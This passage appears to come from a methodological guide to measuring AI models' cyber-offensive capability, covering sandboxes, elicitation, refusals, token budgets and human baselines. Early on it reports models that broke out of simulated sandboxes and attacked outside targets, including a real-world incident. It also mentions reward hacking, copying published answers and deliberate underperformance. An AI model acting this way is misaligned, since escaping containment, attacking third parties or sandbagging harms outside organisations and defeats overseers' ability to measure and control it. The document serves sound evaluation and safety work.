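Internet access can also inflate scores, as it did when Lee and colleagues' agent copied published answers. The web changes daily, so two runs a week apart don't have the same resources. For the hypothetical study, giving each run its own frozen, read-only copy of the approved sites and common tools is better than live access. Models A and B then have identical materials, and runs can't use the copy to leave messages for each other.

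A frozen copy can't reproduce attacks that depend on live services or real people. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real systems and, after the recent failures, should not. AISI still permits internet access but now requires a reason for it. Anthropic will consider allowing it for unreleased models if the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

When behaviour would be too dangerous to allow even then, a second language model can simulate the computer. It makes up plausible output for each command the agent issues, so no command runs and nobody outside can be harmed. The second model may accept an exploit that would fail on a real machine or reject one that would work, so this method measures capability poorly. It is better for measuring propensity, because an attempted attack counts whether or not it would have worked.

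Anthropic used this method to test a possible cause of the incidents. It trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn rewards, then placed it in scenarios where another model simulated every tool. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. The same model before that training did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the two versions differed only in that training, this is good evidence that the training caused the difference, at least in simulation.

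How well simulated rates predict real ones is much less certain. Anthropic reports that in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might have stopped if the targets had been real. But Mythos 5 also stated that its environment was simulated when it attacked real systems, so such statements are weak evidence that a model would not attack real targets. Even a low simulated rate wouldn't show that the real rate is low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

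Evaluators can learn more by varying how real the target looks while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed. If a model attacks less often when the target looks more real, its attack rate in an obvious simulation probably overstates the danger. Anthropic ran this test with edited versions of the Mythos 5 transcript. Stronger hints that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

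## Access, settings and elicitation

Before running models A and B, the evaluator has to settle the version of each model, its safeguards, the scaffold, the tools, and whether the model's reasoning is visible. These choices can change the solve rate, sometimes by more than the difference between two generations of models.

Evaluators need to specify the exact model version, because a name such as Claude Mythos Preview can cover several checkpoints. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guide that two hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one stores the model's weights less precisely. It advises evaluators to try a few tasks first and compare the scores with the developer's published ones, because a large discrepancy may mean that they are testing a degraded copy.

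### Three levels of access

Outside evaluators can only test what the developer lets them use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. The second level includes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples.

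| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Send inputs and read outputs and reasoning; use versions without refusal training; switch filters on and off | Standing instructions, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests; at least 20 business days | What can the model do with this evaluator's scaffold? |
| AL2, grey box | AL1, plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks each token, and the probabilities it assigned | Developer's test methods and settings; at least 20 business days | What could someone get out of the model by training it further? |
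| AL3, white box | AL2, plus viewing and changing the model's internal activity | Full internal test reports and scaffold design; over 20 business days | Does the model have abilities that its outputs don't reveal? |

AL1 gives more access than "black box" suggests, because it includes versions of the model that don't refuse. That is enough to compare how well A and B exploit known flaws. AL2 matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker can fine-tune those too. The benefits of AL3 for closed models are mostly extrapolated from research on open ones. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

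Evaluators often get much less time than these levels require. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little chance to build a suitable scaffold or repeat tests that went wrong, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than the same score after a month. During a month-long evaluation, however, the developer may change the model and release a version the evaluator never tested.

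Without early access, outsiders have to test the public product. Its safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and usage limits may prevent testers from collecting enough runs. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore lists the ability to turn safeguards off, along with fine-tuning access, among the things the institute needs from developers.

### Refusals as a confounder

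A confounder is something other than the factor under study that differs between the groups and affects the result. Refusals are a common one in security tests. If a model refuses a share *r* of its runs and solves a share *p* of those it attempts, its solve rate is:

S = (1 − *r*) × *p*

Suppose model A never refuses and solves 50% of its runs, while model B refuses 30% of its runs and solves 60% of the rest. If refusals count as failures, B's overall solve rate is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. B ranks below A even though it solves more of the runs it attempts, because the test partly measures B's safeguards.

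Dividing B's score by 0.7 would recover the 60%, but that figure would measure B's skill on all the tasks only if B refused hard and easy tasks equally often. A model may well refuse the tasks that look most like real attacks, and those may also be the hardest.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much refusals can affect capability scores. The experiment tested eight models on 20 simple web challenges, with five trials of each. In one condition, the target's address marked it as a practice server on the same machine. In the other, the same server appeared under the address of a real organisation. Six of the eight models were highly proficient in the first condition. In the second, refusal rates among those six ranged from 13% of the challenges for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex,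 which would all have scored zero if only successes were counted.

The refusal rates also changed with the setting. When the researchers embedded the flaws in pages of real websites, Sonnet 4.5 never refused, while GPT-5.2 still refused 62% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't use refusal rates measured in one environment to correct scores from another. These models are older than the ones in AISI's latest tests, so the rates themselves are out of date.

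Evaluators can remove refusals in several ways that aren't equivalent. Switching off the filters leaves the model's refusal training in place. A version without refusal training avoids that problem, but it differs slightly from the model customers get and could differ in skill. An evaluator with neither option can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the safeguards, but jailbreaks can reduce performance. Riegler and colleagues cite earlier work in which jailbroken models lost up to 92% of their accuracy on reasoning tasks. If model B needs a jailbreak and model A doesn't, the jailbreak becomes another confounder.

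To report refusals separately, evaluators have to distinguish them from failures. Access to the model's reasoning helps, for instance when an agent stops early and gives only a vague reason.

### Elicitation and training on the test

Even when a model does not refuse a task, it may perform far below its ability because the prompt is unclear or the scaffold lacks a tool. Elicitation is the work evaluators do after training to bring out that ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques, which include prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, scaffolds that let the model refine its answer, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

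Early security tests missed much of what models could do. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that Meta's CyberSecEval 2 found a 5% success rate on one class of memory errors, which Google's Project Zero raised to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. On another benchmark, InterCode-CTF, earlier work had reported success rates of up to 40%. Five weeks of elicitation at Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, raised this to 92%.

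Gains like these raise the suspicion that the agent was trained on the test. That is the case if information about the reported tasks has influenced the system, whether or not the model's weights changed. Telling an agent to make a plan before it acts is legitimate elicitation, and fine-tuning can be too. But even a one-sentence instruction to look for the type of flaw in one of the reported tasks is training on the test.

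The leak can also happen through selection alone. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the 60 reported tasks, with one run per task, and every prompt gives a 50% chance of success on each run. The 20 scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and the highest will be about 62% on average. Reporting that score overstates performance by about 12 points, even though no prompt contains information about the tasks. Running the selected prompt on separate tasks removes this bias.

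### "It failed, so it cannot do it"

A low score is evidence of safety only if failing a task means being unable to do it. That inference needs these premises:

1. The task had a solution, and the environment and scorer worked.
2. The model tried to solve it.
3. The model had the tools, instructions and budget it needed.
4. There were enough runs for a capable model to succeed at least once.
5. Nobody covered by the claim could get more out of the model than the evaluator did.

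A reference exploit shows that a task has a solution, but the target or the scorer may still have crashed in a particular run, so evaluators have to check the failed runs as well as the successful ones. A run may also fail because the model refused the task, or because it deliberately underperformed, which its outputs alone may not reveal.

Palisade's own agents are an example of the third premise failing. In a hacking competition in March 2025, its three agents solved 5, 3 and 2 of the 62 challenges. Petrov and Volkov explain that the scaffold was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. The scores on those challenges are nearly worthless as evidence about the models. But roughly 20 challenges didn't require that interaction, and the best agent solved at most 5 of them, so the scaffold only partly explains the low scores.

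The number of runs matters because a model with a 20% chance of solving a task fails five independent runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). An attacker who can retry many times may need only one success.

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend, because it concerns what other people will do later. Riegler and colleagues describe a study in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of an 89-task benchmark, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it ran in. An evaluator who picked a scaffold near the bottom of that range could have underestimated the model by a factor of four. Sperisen and colleagues found that Claude models from 2026, working in a coding agent, solved each of RAND's challenges in under an hour, including ones that people using AI tools from 2025 had almost never solved. Both the models and the scaffold had changed, so the retest doesn't separate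 their effects, but it shows that a finding of "too difficult" can soon be out of date.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the assumptions behind capability elicitation, rightly calls its effectiveness "a messy empirical question". Evaluators can make it more plausible that their elicitation was effective by also giving the model help that an attacker wouldn't have, such as the exact location of the flaw. If the model still fails, a somewhat better scaffold is less likely to overturn the result. If it succeeds with the hint, the original failure was close to a success, and the evaluator should report this.

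The amount of elicitation needed also depends on the attacker in the threat model. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their technical skill, expertise and computing resources. An off-the-shelf coding agent may represent a beginner well, but a claim about a government's hackers requires much more thorough elicitation.

### A protocol for elicitation

AISI's protocol, a checklist for its own teams, covers much of the same material as the international guide, which gives more detail on dividing the tasks. The following procedure combines the two.

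AISI's researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis for each experiment. The baseline might be the model in a plain scaffold, against which they can measure every later gain. In their guide, they describe it as best practice to write down, review and approve the experiments before work on the model begins.

**Task sets.** The guide recommends three sets with no tasks in common. An exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 tasks lets evaluators experiment by hand and see how the model behaves. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, is for choosing prompts and settings. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, is used only for the reported result. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. It also says that evaluators must not look at the evaluation set while tuning, and that breaking this separation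 is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

A small pilot exposes egregious failures, and finding and fixing these is a step on AISI's checklist. For example, the two weakest models that Jones and colleagues tested failed mostly because they wrote malformed tool commands or stopped early, and the researchers didn't think the models lacked security knowledge. An evaluator who saw such errors in a pilot could correct the tool instructions before measuring anything.

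According to the guide, evaluators should document what they changed in each iteration, why, and how it affected the results. They can reliably judge the effect of a change only if they change one setting at a time.

Evaluators should log every attempt, including the settings they discarded and why, and mark each run as debugging, development or final. AISI's teams also report techniques that didn't help, partly so that colleagues don't repeat them. Outside readers can use the log to see how hard the evaluators tried, which helps them judge whether a model's failure is good evidence that it lacks the capability.

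After tuning, the evaluator fixes the model version, prompts, scaffold and budget, labels that configuration, and runs it once on the evaluation set. The evaluator can repeat runs on a broken target, but a foolish mistake by the model stays in the result, because correcting it would turn the evaluation set into another tuning set.

### Tools, tips and outside help

Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings. Suppose a plain agent solves 30 tasks out of 100, 34 with written tips, and 40 with better tools. Both changes look worthwhile, but the agent may solve only 37 with both because the tips distract it from using the tools well. A factorial experiment reveals such interactions by testing every combination, which takes four configurations for these two settings.

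*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* describes an experiment that varied the setup of AI agents attempting tasks from NYU CTF Bench. Moving the agents from Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux, to Kali Linux, which has more than 100 security tools preinstalled, raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points, equivalent to 19 more of the benchmark's 200 tasks. Once the agents had good tools, tips for each category of puzzle and prompts written automatically by a model often lowered performance. Using different models to plan and to carry out the plan brought no meaningful benefit.

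The same researchers compared ten models on all 200 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 59%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 52%. This gap is smaller than the gain from changing the operating system, so an evaluator who gave Kali to only one of the two models could easily have reversed their order. The researchers caution that the scores also reflect how well each model works with the scaffold's tools. The tasks are also old and public, so some models may have memorised more answers than others. This makes the comparison between models less trustworthy than the measured effect of the tools, because each model had the same chance to memorise the answers in both environments.

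Prompts may matter less than the effort evaluators spend on them suggests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, tested six system prompts (standing instructions that precede each task) on multiple-choice chemistry and biology questions and found only small differences. This is weak evidence about hacking tasks, because an agent working over many steps probably gains more from good instructions than a model choosing among four answers.

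No single team can be sure that it has found the best scaffold. Petrov and Volkov therefore tried crowdsourcing. In March 2025, they invited anyone to enter an AI agent in a 48-hour competition against human teams, with $7,500 in prizes. It had 20 challenges, which they had chosen so that Palisade's existing agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, but four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19. The best placed 20th among 403 registered teams. (Only 158 of those teams solved anything, so it was in the top 5% of all teams but the top 13% of active ones.)

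One successful team spent about 500 hours on its agent, and another spent 17. Palisade reached the same score by using an existing product, Claude Code, with a suitable prompt. The extra hours may still have helped, because the 500-hour agent ranked higher on speed. Four agents each missed only one challenge, so the test can't show whether any of them was more skilled than the others.

The second competition, in which Palisade's scaffold failed, is harder to interpret. The best AI agent there, CAI, finished 859th of 8,129 teams. *CAI* (2025), its developers' paper, reports that the agent was 22nd after three hours, when they switched it off. Its final rank is therefore a lower limit on what it could have achieved, which readers could not tell from the rank alone.

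The contests are good evidence that outsiders can find ability a competent team has missed. Comparing entries does little to show which model is best, because they also differed in scaffold, effort and running time. The results also depend on who enters. Palisade invited nine companies that build offensive AI and none accepted, although a tenth volunteered. A developer can hardly hold an open contest with an unreleased model, though the results would be most useful before it decides whether to release the model.

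### Token budgets

If the agent doesn't know its token limit, evaluators can use one set of long runs to plot the solve rate at every smaller budget. For example, a run that succeeds after 8 million tokens would also have succeeded under a limit of 10 million and failed under one of 5 million.

Long runs need support from the scaffold. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The smallest window among the models McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the current text passed 130,000 tokens, their scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary written by the model. It also let agents submit up to 999 answers per run, and stopped a run when a second model judged that three or more consecutive answers meant the same thing. Repeated submissions are harmless when the answer is a long random string, but they would inflate scores on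 tasks with short, guessable answers.

AISI tested how the token budget affects performance on its two early ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, using seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. This appears to be a relative gain in completed steps, because Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones at 10 million tokens, and a 59% improvement on that is 15.6, close to the average of 16 in AISI's later results for the model. An attacker needs no technical skill to get this gain and only has to pay for more tokens.

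On separate tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate:

S(T) ≈ S(T₀) + *b* × log₂(T / T₀)

Here T₀ is the starting budget, T the larger one, and *b* the gain per doubling. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take 50 million more tokens, and the next 5.4 would take a further 100 million. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

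In that study, models needed between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* found that tasks that take people longer also require more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the gap between two models depends on the token budget used to compare them. AISI estimates that progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Each rate describes progress at a particular token budget, so neither is the true pace.

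More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that agents benefit most when they can check their own work, for example by running an exploit. Its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and it couldn't determine how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

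For AISI, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. To choose a limit, Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at a task produce these results:

| Limit per run | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | $20 | 1 | $20 |
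| 50 million tokens | $78 | 6 | $13 |
| 200 million tokens | $240 | 8 | $30 |

AISI recommends looking for the limit with the lowest cost per success, here 50 million. That limit is right for estimating what an attack costs someone who wants good value, but too low for measuring what the model can do, because two more attempts succeed with the larger limit and an attacker with a valuable target would pay $30.

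### Equal settings or the best settings for each

Evaluators comparing models can give all of them the same settings or give each the settings that suit it best. AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for every model in its long-running series of cyber tests. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the limit was meant to keep the results comparable. It lets evaluators compare a 2026 model with a 2024 one, but it understates what the newer model can do. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded in nearly all their runs on the longest tasks in the series.

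Identical settings can still favour one model. McFadyen and colleagues set their scaffold to summarise earlier text at a point that suited the smallest context window, so models with larger windows may have lost part of their advantage. A scaffold that a team has refined for months on model A will probably suit A better than model B. The international guide makes a similar point about prompts: a model's poor performance with one prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

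The alternative is open to a different objection. If each model gets its own best settings, a difference in scores may reflect how hard the evaluator worked on each. Let D(equal) be B's lead under common settings, and let *g*A and *g*B be the points that each model gains when it moves from those settings to its own best ones. Then:

D(best) = D(equal) + *g*B − *g*A

If model B leads model A by 10 points under common settings, and individual tuning adds 8 points for A but only 3 for B, the lead shrinks to 5 points. The common settings may have lowered A's score more than B's, or the team may have known A better and found more ways to improve it.

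The choice should follow from the claim:

- If the claim attributes a difference to the models, or tracks progress over time, use identical settings, and choose them in a way that favours neither model.
- If the claim concerns the most a model can do, as in a safety threshold or a statement that it can't do something, use the best settings for each, with the same number of configurations, development tasks and working hours per model.
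- If the claim concerns products, test each one as customers receive it, with its own scaffold and safeguards.

The scoring has to be identical in all three cases, which the guide also requires. Best settings also have to be chosen on separate tasks. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) ran 14 models in 80 agent configurations, or nearly six per model, on 15 challenges. Reporting each model's highest score from such a set would bring back the selection bias seen with the 20 prompts.

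### Settings for models A and B

The hypothetical study tests which of two models is better at exploiting known weaknesses, so its main comparison uses identical settings. The evaluator requests AL1 access to both models and records their exact versions. The developer supplies a variant of each model without refusal training, and the evaluator switches off the filters and saves the full reasoning. If only one model had such a variant, the evaluator would have to compare the ordinary versions and limit the study's claim to them.

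The evaluator then prepares 15 development tasks from eligible flaws not drawn for the 60 reported tasks, excluding any project that appears among the 60. Three tasks, one for each type of software, form the exploratory set. The other 12, one for each combination of software type and difficulty, form the tuning set. The resulting split is nearly the reverse of the guide's percentages because the study needs most of its tasks for the final comparison and has only a few settings to choose. At 5 to 24 person-hours each, the development tasks add 75 to 360 person-hours of work.

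The evaluator uses the exploratory tasks to check that both models can operate the scaffold, and fixes anything that produces malformed commands. On the 12 tuning tasks, the evaluator tests all four combinations of system (plain Linux or Linux with security tools installed) and instructions (with or without tips). Each model attempts each task twice in each combination, for a total of 192 runs (4 combinations × 12 tasks × 2 models × 2 attempts), or 48 per combination.

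Under a rule written in advance, the evaluator keeps an addition only if it raises the two models' total successes by at least 5 in 48 runs. Using the total prevents the evaluator from picking the combination in which B's lead is largest. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Without tips | With tips |
|---|---|---|
| Plain system | 20 of 48 | 23 of 48 |
| Security tools installed | 27 of 48 | 25 of 48 |

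The evaluator keeps the tools, which add 7 successes, and leaves out the tips. The tips add 3 successes on the plain system and lose 2 on the better one, and differences that small could be chance.

Each run has a limit of 50 million tokens, which the agents aren't told about. If several tuning runs succeed only shortly before the limit, the solve rate would probably keep rising with more tokens, so the evaluator either raises the limit for both models or reports the result as performance within 50 million tokens. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, the tuning would cost around $1,900 and the 600 final runs around $6,000, though prices and models have changed since AISI published that figure.

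The evaluator freezes these settings before running either model on any of the 60 tasks. If the tuning runs suggest that one model does much better with a different combination, say by 5 or more successes in its 24 runs, the evaluator plans 300 more runs of that model on the same 60 tasks with its own best settings. The report then gives D(equal) as the answer to the study's question and D(best) as a check on whether the shared settings disadvantaged one model.

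## Comparing models with human experts

To compare model B with security professionals, the hypothetical evaluator needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

Evaluators often use other figures in place of measurements of typical expert performance. Some are estimates, such as AISI's figure of 12 hours for a reverse-engineering task. Cybench uses the fastest team's time in the original competition, which was measured but isn't typical. If 50 equally skilled teams took between 2 and 12 hours, spread evenly, the average team would need 7 hours, while the fastest would finish, on average, in about 2 hours and 12 minutes. A pass mark, such as 70% on a certification exam, is a chosen standard and doesn't show how many professionals would reach it.

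### What has to match

In a fair comparison, people and models have the same task, information, tools and goal. In the hypothetical study, professionals and models would get the same description of each flaw, the same Linux machine with security tools, and the same kind of hidden string to recover.

Giving models and professionals equal information is hard because models learned from a large part of the public internet in training, while professionals remember much less and look things up. If both get a frozen copy of only a few sites, the restriction hurts the professionals more. The evaluator can ask professionals in a pilot which manuals and reference sites they need, and add those to the copy that everyone uses.

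Evaluators cannot remove every difference between models and human experts. Models work fast, don't get tired and are easy to copy. In some of its 2025 competition entries, Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once on different challenges. Long contests favour software even more. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai, a security company using AI models, won a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks. Such a result shows how much a company can find in three months, but not how its system compares with one professional working the same number of hours.

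It is better to report time and cost separately than to slow the models down, which no attacker would do. It is also better to compare one model run with one person's attempt, because counting a task as solved if any of B's five runs succeeds would be unfair to the professionals, who get one attempt each. A human team also has several chances at a task, so its score is not a baseline for one person.

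### Choosing and paying the experts

"Professional" covers people with very different skills. Developers sometimes claim a model scores above the human average without saying how expert those humans were, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, citing work by Wei and colleagues on human baselines. The STREAM reporting standard covers chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend to cybersecurity. It requires developers to describe the people in the baseline and how they were recruited, give performance statistics, list differences from the AI test, and explain how they got people to perform at their best.

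Before recruiting human experts, the evaluator has to define the population, for example people who have been paid to exploit software within the past two years. Certificates and job titles are a reasonable first filter, but a short practical test on a task outside the 60 is better evidence of skill. If the test admits only the top few applicants, the evaluator should describe the result as a baseline for elite professionals.

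Paying human experts a flat fee rewards them for giving up early, while paying them by the hour rewards them for working slowly. An hourly rate with a bonus for each solved task reduces both problems, although it may tempt experts to abandon a hard task for an easier one. Assigning tasks at random prevents experts from picking the tasks that suit them.

**Time limits and abandoned attempts.** The time limit should be long enough for most capable people to finish, since anyone who needs seven hours will fail under a four-hour limit. An abandoned attempt counts as a failure. Suppose one expert solves a task, one runs out of time and one gives up after 40 minutes. The success rate is one in three, but dropping the person who gave up would raise it to one in two. The evaluator can replace an attempt cut short by illness or a broken machine, under the same rule as for broken model runs.

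Many professionals now use AI at work, so banning it makes the human baseline less typical of current practice. But if participants may use AI, the comparison no longer measures human skill. The hypothetical study needs participants who work without AI, and researchers can use screen recordings to check that they do. Measuring how much AI helps participants would require randomly assigning them to work with or without it.

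If only one expert attempts a task and fails, the task could be hard or the expert could be unsuited to it. Three attempts per task give a rough idea of its difficulty, but spreading the attempts over many people matters as much as the number. For 60 tasks, three experts could each attempt all of them, or 18 experts could each attempt 10. Both plans produce 180 attempts, but the first samples only three people, each of whom would have to work for weeks.

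### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had penetration testers and AI agents test the security of a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Penetration testers are professionals whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses they find. The researchers recruited ten testers through referrals, professional organisations and security communities, and selected them using questionnaires about their experience. Each tester received a flat $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

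All ten had relevant credentials or experience, but their strengths differed. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their overall hacking skill between 6 and 8, but only one rated their skill at attacking compiled programs above 6. A group like this would be a reasonable baseline for web applications, but perhaps a weak one for the hypothetical study's network services and programs that open files.

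ARTEMIS is a scaffold in which a supervising model directs other agents, up to eight at once in this study. The researchers ran it in two configurations, A1 with GPT-5 and A2 with a mixture of models. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. People and agents used the same kind of machine.

Each valid flaw earned between 1 and 8 points for severity. It also earned points for how difficult it was to detect (*DC*) and exploit (*EC*), each on a scale from 1 to 10:

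- exploited flaw: *DC* + *EC*
- flaw confirmed but not exploited: *DC* − 0.2 × *EC*

| Rank | Entrant | Reports | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional P1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS A2 | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional P2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional P4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS A1 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
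| 8 | Professional P8 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| 11 | GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

A2's high rank doesn't depend much on the formula, since A2 would also be second on severity alone, and third on complexity or on the number of valid flaws. P4's rank depends heavily on the formula, because P4 had the highest severity score but received little credit for flaws that were confirmed but not exploited. The human participants were told to work as they would for a client and give the best value, whereas the agents were told to find, exploit and log every vulnerability. A professional who saw no value for the client in exploiting a confirmed flaw would have lost points for following the instructions.

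The formula also doesn't penalize false reports. The human experts submitted 71 reports, of which one was false and one was a duplicate. A2 submitted 11 reports, two of them false. A1 submitted four false reports and one duplicate. A client has to pay somebody to check each report, so the ranking makes the agents look somewhat more useful than they were.

Lin and colleagues report that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version is A1, which came seventh. A2 cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, and the $60 is based on an average American salary, without an employer's other costs. Lin and colleagues paid their human participants about $200 an hour if they worked for ten hours, more than three times the cost of A2.

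Two details make the ranking harder to interpret. P1 had done significant reconnaissance before receiving a machine, which probably helped. The researchers also designed a second version of their scaffold after analysing how P2 had worked on the same network. If A2 used that version, it benefited indirectly from P2's attempt.

A2 beat nine of the ten professionals, but that doesn't show it would beat 90% of all professionals. Even if the ten were a random sample and A2 would get the same score every time, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would beat runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The ten were actually volunteers, and the study reports only one trial of each configuration. The professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. Codex outscored P7, the lowest scorer, and P1 outscored every agent, so a comparison with only one professional would have depended on who was chosen.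 Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for meaningful hypothesis tests.

Testing ten people was enough to show that an agent built on 2025 models could find serious flaws in a real network and perform within the range of working professionals. It was also enough to show large qualitative differences between the agent and the people. Eight of the ten found a serious flaw through a graphical interface that neither version of ARTEMIS could use properly. Both versions broke into an old server that people had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load it. The comparison doesn't extend to defended networks, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

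### NeuroGrid

Competitions can attract far more people than a study can afford to hire. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and sells security training, held a 72-hour event called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* analyses the 958 human teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. Averaged over the challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top 25% of teams, 2.3 among the top 10% and 1.69 among the top 5%.

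Much of the 3.2 ratio comes from teams that solved nothing, which make up 54% of the human teams and about 28% of the AI teams. Among teams with at least one success, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Some of the unsuccessful human teams may have looked at one puzzle and left, in which case their scores are weak evidence of human ability.

The averaging method raises the figure further. Hack The Box calculated the ratio of AI to human solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, and on a much harder challenge the rates are 4% and 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, but the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about 2.1 times the human teams' rate. For NeuroGrid, the published percentages imply an overall ratio of about 2.7.

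Part of the fall to 1.69 is also arithmetic, because the highest possible ratio shrinks as the human teams get better. If human teams solve half the challenges, for example, no AI team can do more than twice as well. If the percentiles apply within each group, the top 5% contains only 6 AI teams and about 48 human ones. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. There were eight times as many human teams, so an exceptional result was more likely among them, which makes this gap weaker evidence of human superiority. But every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges, so there were real gaps in what the AI teams could do.

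Published accounts conflict on speed. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge, based on median times. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. Both describe the best AI teams as several times faster than the best human teams. These times exclude teams that worked on a challenge for hours and failed.

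Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a controlled comparison. Human and AI teams had the same challenges and the same amount of time, but people chose which group to join. To enter an AI team, they needed an agent that could connect to the competition's systems, so those who did were probably more technically skilled and committed than the average entrant in the human group. Their agents might have done worse if other people had run them.

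The AI teams also had human help, which could be substantial. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes how a one-person AI team came fifth. 0ca started with a free model, moved to stronger ones, watched for agents that had stopped and prompted them to try something else. 0ca solved five challenges by working interactively with a coding assistant, in what the paper calls a "human-in-the-loop" phase. 0ca had little money or time, and a stronger model tried only on the last day solved four more challenges. The fifth place therefore reflects the models, the scaffold, the budget and one person's judgement, and the ranking doesn't show how much each contributed.

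NeuroGrid is good evidence that entrants who used AI agents outperformed the typical entrant by a wide margin in late 2025, but it can't show how much of that advantage came from the AI.

### Who else is in the competition

A placing depends heavily on the field. Claude's results in five of the competitions that Anthropic entered in 2025 were as follows.

| Competition | Intended entrants | Challenges solved | Place |
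|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | High-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs Human | Anyone | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Airbnb | Invited technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
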